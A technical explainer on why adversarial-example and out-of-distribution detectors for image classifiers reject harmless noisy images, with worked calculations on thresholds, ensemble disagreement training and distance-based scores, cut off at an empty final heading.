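# Why adversarial and out-of-distribution image detectors reject harmless noisy images, and what it costs to stop them

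## How a detector decides to reject an image, and how noise is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The small test dataset CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and the much larger ImageNet-1k has a thousand classes, mostly of animals and objects. A plain classifier returns a class from its list, often with high confidence, even when a picture shows something outside the list or someone has doctored the picture to mislead it. Engineers therefore sometimes add a detector, which gives every input a score and rejects the input when the score passes a threshold. The system does not classify rejected inputs.

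What happens after a rejection depends on the application. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier that should refuse selfies and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets something that was not in its training data. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) classes detection as a defence for a model already in use, when the defender controls only the inputs. Many detectors leave the classifier unchanged, so they are easy to add. But they also reject some harmless pictures, including some with a little noise, blur or compression that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

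### What a detector is supposed to catch

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see, according to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025). An attacker with full access to the network calculates how each pixel affects its error, then shifts all the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps and brings the image back within a set limit whenever the change exceeds it. NIST also warns that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that researchers had tested against weak ones. A detector's success against attackers who don't know it is there may therefore be poor evidence of how it would perform against attackers who do.

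An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data and can cause problems even if nobody has tampered with it. Researchers disagree about what should count as different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. Semantic shift means the image shows a class absent from training, such as a bicycle for a system that never learned bicycles. Covariate shift means the image shows a known class that looks different, such as familiar objects at night.

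Yang and colleagues classify adversarial examples as covariate shift, and benign noise belongs in the same category. Benign noise is random change that no attacker chose and that leaves the correct label recognisable. A grainy photograph of a cat has undergone covariate shift, but "cat" is still the right label. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that existing detectors rely so heavily on appearance that they easily mistake such images for OOD ones. Whether a detector should accept them is disputed.

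### Setting the threshold

The oldest kind of score is the classifier's confidence. The network produces one number per class, f₁, f₂ and so on, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing each exp(fᵢ) by the sum of exp(fⱼ) over all the classes. With three classes, outputs of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.94, while outputs of 2, 1 and 1 give 0.58. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) accept an image when a refined version of this top probability is above a threshold, in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Other detectors measure something suspicious directly, such as odd behaviour in the network's inner layers, and reject the image when the score is too high. Reversing the sign of a confidence score makes it work the same way, so from here on a high score means a suspicious image.

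No score has a natural cut-off, so designers usually choose one from clean images alone, by deciding how many of them the system can tolerate rejecting. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) scores n clean images that played no part in building the detector and sorts the scores from low to high. It then sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of clean images to be rejected. With 999 images and α = 5%, that is the 950th score. If the next clean image comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 places in the ranking, 50 of which are above the threshold.

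The argument fails when the images in use differ, for example in their noise, from those used to set the threshold. The remedy is to recalibrate the detector by resetting its threshold on harmless images like those in use.

Even on clean data, the rejection rate depends on how many calibration images are used and whether they are new to the system. Yun and colleagues set a target of rejecting 5% of clean images. With 100 calibration images, the share of new clean images rejected varied from one draw to another with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation fell to a quarter of a point. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on training data with the aim of rejecting 10% of normal inputs. Across 96 combinations of model and data, including text and documents as well as images, the detectors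 rejected 19.4%. With thresholds set on held-out data, they rejected 10.0%.

Common targets allow a detector to reject at most 5% or 1% of clean images. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) sets the limit at 1% and counts only clean images that the classifier labels correctly, on the grounds that losing a significant fraction of correct answers is unacceptable however many attacks the detector stops.

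### Counting what is lost

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the detector rejects. The detection rate is the share of attack or OOD inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Many papers on OOD detection call the normal images "positive". Their main figure, "FPR at 95% TPR", is therefore the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones. Liang and colleagues cut it from 34.7% to 4.3% in one CIFAR-10 test. In this report's terms, the FPR was 5% both times and the detection rate rose from 65.3% to 95.7%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same quantity on a much harder set of pictures, those in ImageNet's own test collection that belong to none of its thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". No combination of classifier and detector got below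 51%, so the best detection rate at an FPR of 5% was 49%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) instead calls the anomalies positive, so the same phrase means the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies.

Another measure, AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random target input as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 50%. AUROC is convenient for ranking detectors, but it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would choose, and *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* omits it for that reason.

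Two other measures, unlike those above, take into account whether the system's answers are right. Accepted accuracy is the share of accepted inputs that are classified correctly. The correct-and-accepted rate is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and classified correctly. The two can move in opposite directions. The table follows 100 invented harmless images as the detector becomes stricter. The classifier alone would label 90 of them correctly.

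| Images rejected | Images answered | Answered correctly | Accepted accuracy | Correct-and-accepted rate | Good answers thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 84 | 93% | 84% | 6 |
| 40 | 60 | 58 | 97% | 58% | 32 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% | 70 |

The system in the last row makes no mistakes but is nearly useless. Real detectors follow the same pattern. Without a detector, Yun and colleagues' classifier labels 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With their detector set to an FPR of 5%, the correct-and-accepted rate is 88.7%. It falls to 71.7% at an FPR of 25% and to 48.7% at 50%. Dividing each rate by the share of images accepted gives accepted accuracies of roughly 93%, 96% and 97%.

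Attack tests often use a more forgiving rule. *GAT* (2019), which describes a classifier with a reject option, requires a clean image to be accepted and correctly labelled, but counts any perturbed image as properly handled if the system rejects it. A detector that rejected every perturbed image, however small the change, would therefore get full marks on the perturbed half of the test. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this rule has no penalty for rejecting a slightly changed image. In their example, a car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, so it may not respond correctly and a person has to step in.

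How strict a detector should be also depends on how often attacks come. Yun and colleagues calculate a single accuracy for a mixed stream of clean images and FGSM attacks, counting a rejected attack as a success. If half the inputs are attacks, a threshold with 10% FPR gives 90.9% accuracy, against 81.6% for a threshold with 1% FPR. If one input in a hundred is an attack, the stricter threshold does worse, 84.7% against 91.6%, because it rejects many more clean images than attacks. The classifier with no detector would reach 91.8% on that mix. This measure counts a successful attack and a rejected clean image as equal errors, but an operator worried about attacks would weigh them differently.

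### How far noise moves an image

A computer represents a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Here, each number runs from 0 to 1. Perturbation size is the distance between the original list and the changed one, and researchers mostly measure it in two ways. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

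Take noise that changes each of d numbers by a random amount, independently and evenly spread between −e and e. Its L-infinity size is at most e. For the L2 size, start with a single number. The average of the squared change u² over the interval is

(1/2e) × ∫ u² du, from −e to e, = e²/3.

Adding up d such terms gives d × e²/3 on average, and the square root gives the typical distance:

**L2 size ≈ e × √(d/3)**

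For a CIFAR-10 image, d/3 is 1,024 and its square root is 32. Noise with e = 0.02 changes each colour value by at most about 5 on the usual 0–255 scale, but it moves the whole image by 32 × 0.02 = 0.64. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017) used this noise in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* and reported a mean distance of 0.6. On MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 grey pixels each, they used e = 0.1 and reported 1.6, where the formula gives 1.62.

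For any square colour image, the formula simplifies to e times the side length in pixels. The same faint noise on a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph therefore gives a distance of 4.48, so L2 sizes can't be compared directly across datasets with different image sizes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the standard deviation of the distance is under 1% of its mean, so practically every noisy copy is about 0.64 from the original.

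An attacker who can move an image by that distance, 0.64, can do a lot of damage. Yun and colleagues ran an L2 version of PGD against a CIFAR-10 classifier with no detector. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 40% when the attack could move each image by up to 0.1, to below 1% at 0.3, and to zero at 0.6. Random noise of the same length is far less harmful because it spreads over all 3,072 directions. Noise with e = 0.02 typically moves the image by e/√3, or about 0.012, along any one direction, including the one that would change the label. An attacker who uses the full 0.64 in that direction moves the image about 55 times as far.

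This difference causes the false alarms. A detector has no copy of the original image, so it cannot measure the distance directly. But if its score responds to the total amount of pixel change, regardless of direction, the score will rise for both grain and attacks.

Neither distance matches how different two images look to people. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce an L2 change far larger than 0.64, yet nobody would notice. Both distances work well for measuring noise but poorly for blur, compression or a change of camera.

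### A worked example of shifting scores

A toy model shows how noise, the threshold and missed attacks hang together. Its numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real detector.

Suppose the scores of clean images follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then rejects 5% of clean images. If the scores of attacks have the same spread but a mean of 3, the detector catches about 91% of attacks.

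Suppose the images the detector receives in use become slightly noisy. The classifier still labels them correctly, but the noise adds 1 to every harmless score. The average harmless score is now only 0.645 below the threshold, and the detector rejects about 26% of harmless images. Recalibrating on noisy images raises the threshold by 1, to 2.645, and brings the FPR back to 5%. The attack scores have not changed, so the detection rate drops to about 64%. The next table repeats this calculation for other amounts of noise.

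| Noise adds to harmless scores | FPR at the old threshold | Threshold that restores 5% FPR | Detection rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.645 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 2.145 | 80% |
| 1 | 26% | 2.645 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 3.145 | 44% |
| 2 | 64% | 3.645 | 26% |

Noise also raises the FPR at a stricter threshold. A threshold of 2.326 rejects 1% of clean images and catches 75% of attacks. When noise adds 1 to the score, the FPR rises to about 9%. This is lower than the 26% at the looser threshold, but it is a ninefold increase rather than a fivefold one. AUROC changes much less, from about 98% for attacks against clean images to 92% for attacks against noisy ones, and both would look like good results in a published table.

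This drop in detection assumes that attack scores stay the same. If the attacker's images pass through the same noisy camera and the noise also adds 1 to their scores, those scores centre at 4, and the threshold of 2.645 again catches 91% of them. Raising the threshold to accept harmless noisy images therefore makes the detector miss more of the attacks that arrive without the noise.

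## An ensemble trained to disagree about noisy images

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that all label the same image. If its members disagree, the image may be unusual, so disagreement can serve as a suspicion score. In 2017 Bagnall and colleagues built a detector of this kind and trained its members to disagree about images with random noise, hoping that they would then disagree about adversarial examples too. The detector stopped some attacks almost completely. It also rejected 30% of harmless noisy images in one dataset and 39% in another.

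### How the training produces disagreement

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a number called the loss. Here the loss has two parts:

**J = Jₑ + λ × Jₐ**

Jₑ is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong answers, averaged over all members. On each clean image, a member that gives the correct class probability p gets a penalty of −ln p, which is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and 0.69 for p = 0.5.

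Jₐ measures how much the members agree on a noisy copy of the same image. The noise is evenly spread between −η and η. The agreement between two members is the sum of the products of their probabilities for each class. If both give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, their agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If one instead gives "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9, it drops to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Jₐ is the average over all pairs of members (ten pairs in an ensemble of five). The weight λ sets how much agreement on noisy images counts relative to errors on clean ones.

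The correct label appears only in Jₑ, so agreement on a noisy copy raises the loss even when every member is right. Bagnall and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, since networks often cope well with slight random noise. They reason that members that react differently to changed images will draw different boundaries between the classes, so an attack that pushes an image across one member's boundary may not push it across the others.

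But the members can lower Jₐ most directly by responding to the noise itself. Two confident members can have low agreement only if they favour different classes, and then at least one of them is wrong. The false alarms on noisy images therefore follow from the objective. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) instead added a little noise to the training data of an ordinary voting ensemble, which made its members somewhat more robust.

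### Rank voting and the threshold

To score an image, each member ranks the ten classes, giving 0 to the most likely, 1 to the next and so on. The detector adds up the ranks for each class, and the lowest total is the disagreement score. Suppose three of five members put "cat" first, one puts it second and one third. The total for "cat" is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and if no other class has a lower total, the score is 3. When all five members put the same class first, the score is 0. The highest possible score is 22, because the ten totals average 22.5 and the lowest is a whole number that can't be above the average.

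Bagnall and colleagues used five members on each dataset. The MNIST members had a single hidden layer of 128 units, and the CIFAR-10 members were standard convolutional networks. The system rejected images with scores above 2 on MNIST and above 5 on CIFAR-10. For an accepted image, it added up the members' probabilities and returned the class with the highest sum.

The researchers chose the training noise, η = 0.18 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, by checking the false positive rate and the detection of FGSM attacks on validation images. They then set the thresholds as low as they could while still rejecting few clean images, but this step did not limit how many noisy images the detector could reject.

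### What happened to harmless noisy images

The test noise was the same kind as the training noise but weaker, at most 0.1 per pixel value on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. The first three rows of the table are published results, and the others are calculated from them. For example, the detector accepted 60.8% of noisy CIFAR-10 images, and 83.9% of those had the right label, so the correct-and-accepted rate is 0.608 × 83.9% = 51.0%.

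| Share of images | MNIST, clean | MNIST, noisy | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.9% | 30.4% | 4.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy if nothing is rejected | 98.5% | 97.3% | 81.6% | 76.9% |
| Accepted accuracy | 98.8% | 99.7% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct-and-accepted rate | 97.9% | 69.4% | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Correct but rejected | 0.6% | 27.9% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| Wrong and rejected | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 13.3% |

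Noise alone lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. With the detector in place, the share of images that got a correct answer fell by 29 points. The drop on MNIST was about as large, although the noise hardly affected the classifier there. On both datasets, the system rejected roughly a quarter of all noisy images even though it had labeled them correctly.

The rejections prevented some errors. The ensemble would have mislabelled about two-thirds of the rejected clean CIFAR-10 images and about one-third of the rejected noisy ones. On noisy MNIST, the detector rejected 11 images the ensemble would have labelled correctly for every one it would have mislabelled.

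Accuracy on accepted images does not reflect these extra rejections. It was the same for clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images, and higher for noisy MNIST images than for clean ones. Bagnall and colleagues present the high accuracy on accepted noisy images as partial compensation for the extra sensitivity, but it helps only an operator who can leave a third of the images unclassified.

They tested only one noise size per dataset, so the results don't show how rejection grows with noise. They avoided stronger noise on CIFAR-10 because it caused many misclassifications and so no longer counted as benign. Testing weaker noise could have shown whether rejections begin at a level that barely affects the classifier or only near 0.02. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results can't be combined into one curve because the networks, thresholds and images all differ.

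### Noise compared with attacks

The next table compares the CIFAR-10 noise result with several attacks from the same experiments. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the L2 change small. Unless otherwise noted, the attacker knows the ensemble's parameters but tries only to cause a wrong label. The last column is calculated from the published rates and includes images that the ensemble gets wrong even without an attack.

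| CIFAR-10 images | Mean L2 distance moved | Rejected | Accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 4.6% | 15% |
| Random noise | 0.6 | 39.2% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 0.03 | 42.6% | 35% |
| Basic iterative | 1.0 | 48.8% | 50% |
| Basic iterative, also seeking agreement | 1.0 | 27.1% | 49% |
| C&W | 2.3 | 68.1% | 30% |
| C&W, attacker unaware of the detector | 1.3 | 6.4% | 47% |
| FGSM | 1.7 | 99.8% | under 1% |

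The detector rejected 48.8% of basic iterative attacks and 39.2% of noisy images, so a rejection is weak evidence of such an attack. In an even mix of the two, 45% of rejections would be false alarms. If one image in a hundred were an attack and the rest were noisy, about 99% of rejections would be false alarms.

When the attacker also tried to make the ensemble's members agree, the detection rate fell to 27.1%, well below the rejection rate for noise. But more of the attacked images kept their correct label, so the share accepted with a wrong label stayed at about half.

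DeepFool moved images only a twentieth as far as the noise did, yet the detector rejected them slightly more often. The attack stops just past a boundary between classes, where ensemble members with slightly different boundaries are likely to disagree. Noise is therefore only one cause of a high score, and an attack can get away from the boundary by moving the image further. Bagnall and colleagues tried a C&W attack that pushed images much deeper into the wrong class, at a mean distance of 3.3. The detector rejected 7.0% of them, and the ensemble's accuracy fell to 9.6%. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) found a similar pattern in ensembles of decision trees. A score based on the ensemble's uncertainty worked well on the attacks closest to the original inputs, but less well on larger changes, and it ranked some normal inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

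### What would make the detector more tolerant

Weaker training noise should help, because the members would no longer learn to disagree about images as noisy as those in the test. The researchers tried different values of η but published results on noisy images only for the values they chose. They chose partly by how well the ensemble detected FGSM attacks, so weaker noise might have meant missing more of them.

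A smaller λ would put less pressure on the members to disagree, and at λ = 0 they become an ordinary ensemble. The 2017 paper doesn't report the λ used in training. The λ it varies in its attack experiments is a different quantity, the weight the attacker gives to agreement.

Raising the threshold is the easiest change, since it requires no retraining. An operator could recalibrate on noisy images until the detector rejected, say, 5% of them. The scores are whole numbers, so the rejection rate would move in steps and might miss the target. The detector would also miss more attacks, but how many more is unknown, because Bagnall and colleagues report only one threshold per dataset. The detector caught nearly all FGSM attacks at the old threshold, and their scores may have been far above it, but half of the basic iterative attacks already scored below it.

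The experiments also lack a comparison ensemble trained without the Jₐ term, so they don't show how much of the noise sensitivity came from training for disagreement. Ordinary ensembles are somewhat sensitive to noise too. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this in five independently trained classifiers of satellite images. They used mutual information, which is the entropy (spread) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is zero when all members give identical probabilities. It averaged 0.023 on clean images, 0.252 on images with random noise and 0.288 on heavily blurred ones. The noise was much stronger than in the 2017 test, so these figures don't show how an ordinary ensemble would have done there.

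### Later ensembles that use disagreement

Anumasa and colleagues then used almost the same method as the 2017 detector to detect OOD images, with blur in place of noise. They attached five small output layers to each trained network and trained these layers to classify clean images correctly but disagree with one another on blurred ones. With three networks, this raised the detection rate at a 5% FPR from 77.7% to 85.3% for aerial photographs from another collection. With a different type of network, the rate rose only from 65.7% to 68.0%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

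Anumasa and colleagues chose blur because it caused strong disagreement while preserving the coarse layout of the scene. Some blurred training images were therefore probably still recognisable, and the training pushed the output layers to disagree about those too. They report no rejection rate for blurred or noisy scenes of known classes. They varied the weight on disagreement from 0.1 to 0.5, and the setting they chose came within about 1.2 percentage points of the best detection result. A low weight might therefore keep most of the benefit, but its effect on false alarms is untested.

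Other designs avoid training members to disagree about harmless images. In *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the members learn to disagree about adversarial examples, and the detector rejects images whose predictions have high entropy. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), Pang, Xu and colleagues trained on clean images and let the members agree on the correct class, encouraging them to differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes. For a picture of a dog, one member might give its leftover probability to "car" and "frog", and another to "truck" and "cat". Their three-network ensemble had an error rate of 6.56% on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 6.78% for an ordinary ensemble. They also used these differences as a detection score, but tested it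 only on clean images and strong attacks, so it is unknown whether benign noise would trigger it.

The simplest rule, which needs no disagreement training, is to flag an image when two models give it different classes. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses this rule. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) measured how often a rule of this kind rejects or mislabels clean MNIST images as the ensemble grows. Their system answers only if every model agrees. With two models it rejected 5.0% of the images and mislabelled 1.3%. With five it rejected 8.1% and mislabelled 0.3%, and with ten it rejected 9.7% and mislabelled 0.1%.

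Averaging the same ten models' predictions, without rejecting any images, gave an error rate of 1.5%. For every hundred clean images, the unanimity rule avoided 1.4 errors but lost about 8 correct answers. For harder tasks where unanimity would reject too many images, Jonas and Evans suggest accepting an answer even if a small fraction of the models disagree, or treating related classes as the same.

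Disagreement may also be an inefficient way to find errors. In simulations in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a reviewer who could check a fixed number of cases found fewer errors by checking the cases with the most disagreement than by checking those whose average prediction had the highest entropy. Still, *AMDS* (2026) uses the idea outside images, treating disagreement among six models as a sign of attack on a computer network.

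### How ensembles fared against stronger attacks

The detection rates from 2017 were measured against the attacks of that time. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined three existing detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling all three required changes 60% larger, but images that fooled one detector often fooled the others, so the combination was not significantly more secure. This rule also increases false alarms. If three detectors each reject 5% of clean images and their mistakes are independent, together they reject about 14%.

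*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) designed attacks for three ensembles, including the one by Pang and colleagues. That ensemble's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01. The original PGD test used only 10 steps. Using 250 larger steps cut accuracy to 10%, and repeated attempts with a second type of attack reduced it to zero. With changes of up to 0.031, accuracy fell to below 5% for one of the other ensembles and to 1.5% for the other. These attacks targeted the ensembles' labels, not Pang and colleagues' detection score, and none targeted the 2017 detector.

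A newer ensemble, which combines predictions from several layers of one network, also proved vulnerable to attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 62% to 11%. That system never rejects an image, so the result is more relevant to ensembles in general than to detectors.

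## Detectors based on distance from the training images

Unlike the ensembles in the previous section, which needed several classifiers, a detector can use a single network and check whether its inner layers respond to a new image as they did to the training images. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, that marks a point in space. Training images of the same class tend to form a cluster, so the detector treats an image far from every cluster as suspicious. But random noise can also move an image away from its cluster, even when its class is still obvious.

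### Three scores

The first score is kernel density. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) measures it in the last hidden layer, just before the class outputs. The detector takes the class that the network predicts and compares the new image's features z with the features zᵢ of the n training images in that class:

**density(x) = (1/n) × Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / σ²)**

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 to the sum and one at distance 2 contributes 0.02. The detector rejects images with low density. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that this rule assumes adversarial examples lie outside the region occupied by ordinary images.

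Kernel density treats all directions alike, but features vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the average features μ of each class, along with a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

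**M(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)**

If the directions vary independently, this is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by the variance in its direction. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score where the variance is 4, but 400 where it is 0.01. The detector calculates a score at every layer and takes a weighted sum, with weights that a logistic regression learned from labelled examples. Some directions may have no variance, which makes Σ impossible to invert. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this is common and that a pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions, replaces Σ⁻¹.

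The third score, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them quadruples the number of neighbours. In a solid block, it multiplies the number by eight. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate the dimension from the distances r₁, r₂, … rₖ to the k nearest training images:

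**LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) × Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]**

The LID is 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for four at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. A high score therefore means the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because natural images occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and an attack can push an image off that surface in any direction. To show the advantage of LID over density, they compare a normal point and an adversarial point with the same kernel density, 0.92, and the same average distance to their neighbours. The normal point has an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point has an LID of 4.36. But random noise can also push an image off the surface, so this argument alone doesn't explain why a detector would accept noisy images.

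### Why noise inflates a Mahalanobis score

Write v for z − μ, the clean image's deviation from its class average. Add noise n that has mean zero and variance s² in every direction and doesn't depend on the image. The new score is

(v + n)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v + n) = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v + 2vᵀ Σ⁻¹ n + nᵀ Σ⁻¹ n.

The first term is the clean score. The second averages zero because the noise does. In the third, products of noise in two different directions also average zero, while each squared noise value averages s². What remains is s² times the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹, which is called the trace:

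**average noisy score = clean score + s² × trace(Σ⁻¹)**

The trace equals 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + …, where the λs are the variances of the training data along its independent directions. Directions in which the training images hardly vary have the smallest λs, so they contribute most of the increase.

Suppose there are only two directions, with variances of 4 and 0.01, and the noise has variance s² = 0.04. These numbers are invented.

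| Average contribution to the score | Wide direction (variance 4) | Narrow direction (variance 0.01) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Added by noise | 0.01 | 4 | 4.01 |
| Noisy image | 1.01 | 5 | 6.01 |

The noise triples the average score, and nearly all of the increase comes from the narrow direction. The ordinary squared distance from the class average rises by only 2%, from 4.01 to 4.09. If the features are normally distributed, a score threshold of 5.99 rejects 5% of clean images and about 33% of noisy ones.

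One remedy is to estimate the covariance from noisy training images. The two variances become 4.04 and 0.05, the average score of noisy images returns to 2, and the threshold of 5.99 again rejects 5%. But the detector becomes less sensitive to attacks in the narrow direction. An attack that shifts an image by 0.5 in that direction adds 25 to the average score under the original covariance but only 5 under the new one.

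The derivation applies to noise added in the space where the detector measures distance. In a real system, noise enters through the pixels, and the network amplifies it in some directions and dampens it in others. If the layers act on small noise like a matrix J, the increase becomes s² × trace(Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J). A network that keeps noise out of the narrow directions will therefore cause few false alarms. Noise can also change which class is nearest to the image, which lowers its score, so the formula gives an upper limit on the average increase.

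The score also seems to depend little on how clearly an image belongs to its class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaced the class averages with a single average for all training images, and detection was almost as good. This fits the derivation, in which noise raises the score even if the classifier labels the image with high confidence.

### Noisy images and kernel density

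Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) compared the kernel densities of clean, noisy and attacked images in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and noise spread evenly between −0.04 and 0.04, on a pixel scale with a total range of 1. This is twice the noise in the ensemble test discussed in the previous section, and it moves an image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.28. The classifier still made few errors on the noisy images.

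With ordinary training, the noisy images had quite different densities from the clean ones. The detector could not distinguish noisy images from two kinds of attack, a high-confidence version of C&W and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Any density threshold high enough to catch most of those attacks would also have rejected many noisy images. Pang and colleagues published histograms of the densities but no rejection rates, so the FPR on noisy images is unknown.

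They then replaced the training loss with their own, reverse cross-entropy, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of zero and to divide the probability equally among the wrong classes. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, the target is 0 for "cat" and 1/9 for each of the other nine classes. After training, the system reverses the signs of the network's outputs, so the correct class gets the highest score. This training confines the clean images of each class to a narrow region of the last hidden layer. Noisy images then had densities similar to clean ones and were easy to distinguish from the attacks.

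The new loss barely changed accuracy on clean images. The error rate went from 7.13% to 7.02% in one network and from 6.49% to 6.60% in a larger one. AUROC rose from 85.8% to 95.4% for JSMA and from 75.4% to 91.8% for high-confidence C&W, but fell slightly for FGSM, from 99.7% to 98.0%. The method requires no example attacks or noisy images, but the operator has to retrain the classifier. It also offers limited protection against an attacker who knows about the detector. Pang and colleagues tested it with an attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed to raise an image's density score as well as change its label, and 88% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images scored at least as high as the median training image. However, the attack had to change the images about three times as much as it did with ordinary training.

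Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, measured how much noise weakens a kernel density detector. They added Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to MNIST digits, with the same mean and variance as the pixel changes made by an FGSM attack. In one test, they also added noise to the training images, retrained the classifier, refitted the detector and made new attacks on the new classifier. In another, called the mismatch case, they trained the classifier and detector on clean images and tested them on clean, noisy and attacked ones. The table gives AUROC for the 2017 kernel density detector and for their own score.

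| Training images | Harmless test images | Kernel density | Miller and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Clean | Clean and noisy | 78.3% | 92.0% |

The last row understates the problem because it mixes clean images with noisy ones. If there were equal numbers of each, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups. The detector reached 97.5% when separating attacks from clean images, so it must have reached about 59% when separating them from noisy images, not far above guessing. The same calculation gives about 87% for the other score.

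That score uses two signs of an attack. An attacked image should look unusual for the class the network predicts and unusually typical of its original class. Noise should make an image less typical of its own class without making it resemble another, which may be why the score held up better. The first row of the table shows that this tolerance of noise barely reduced performance on clean digits.

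Retraining on noisy images did not restore either detector's original performance, even though the retrained classifier labelled about 97% of noisy digits correctly. Miller and colleagues tried this only on MNIST. They added no noise to CIFAR-10 because they considered its colour images already noisy.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, a more elaborate version of the detector rejected 8.5% of all images (its false positive rate) and 15.9% of those the classifier got wrong. Since the classifier was right 89.5% of the time, the detector rejected about four correctly classified images for every misclassified one. About 83% of all images were both classified correctly and accepted. Accuracy on the accepted images was about 90%, less than one percentage point higher than without the detector.

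### Noisy images as harmless training examples

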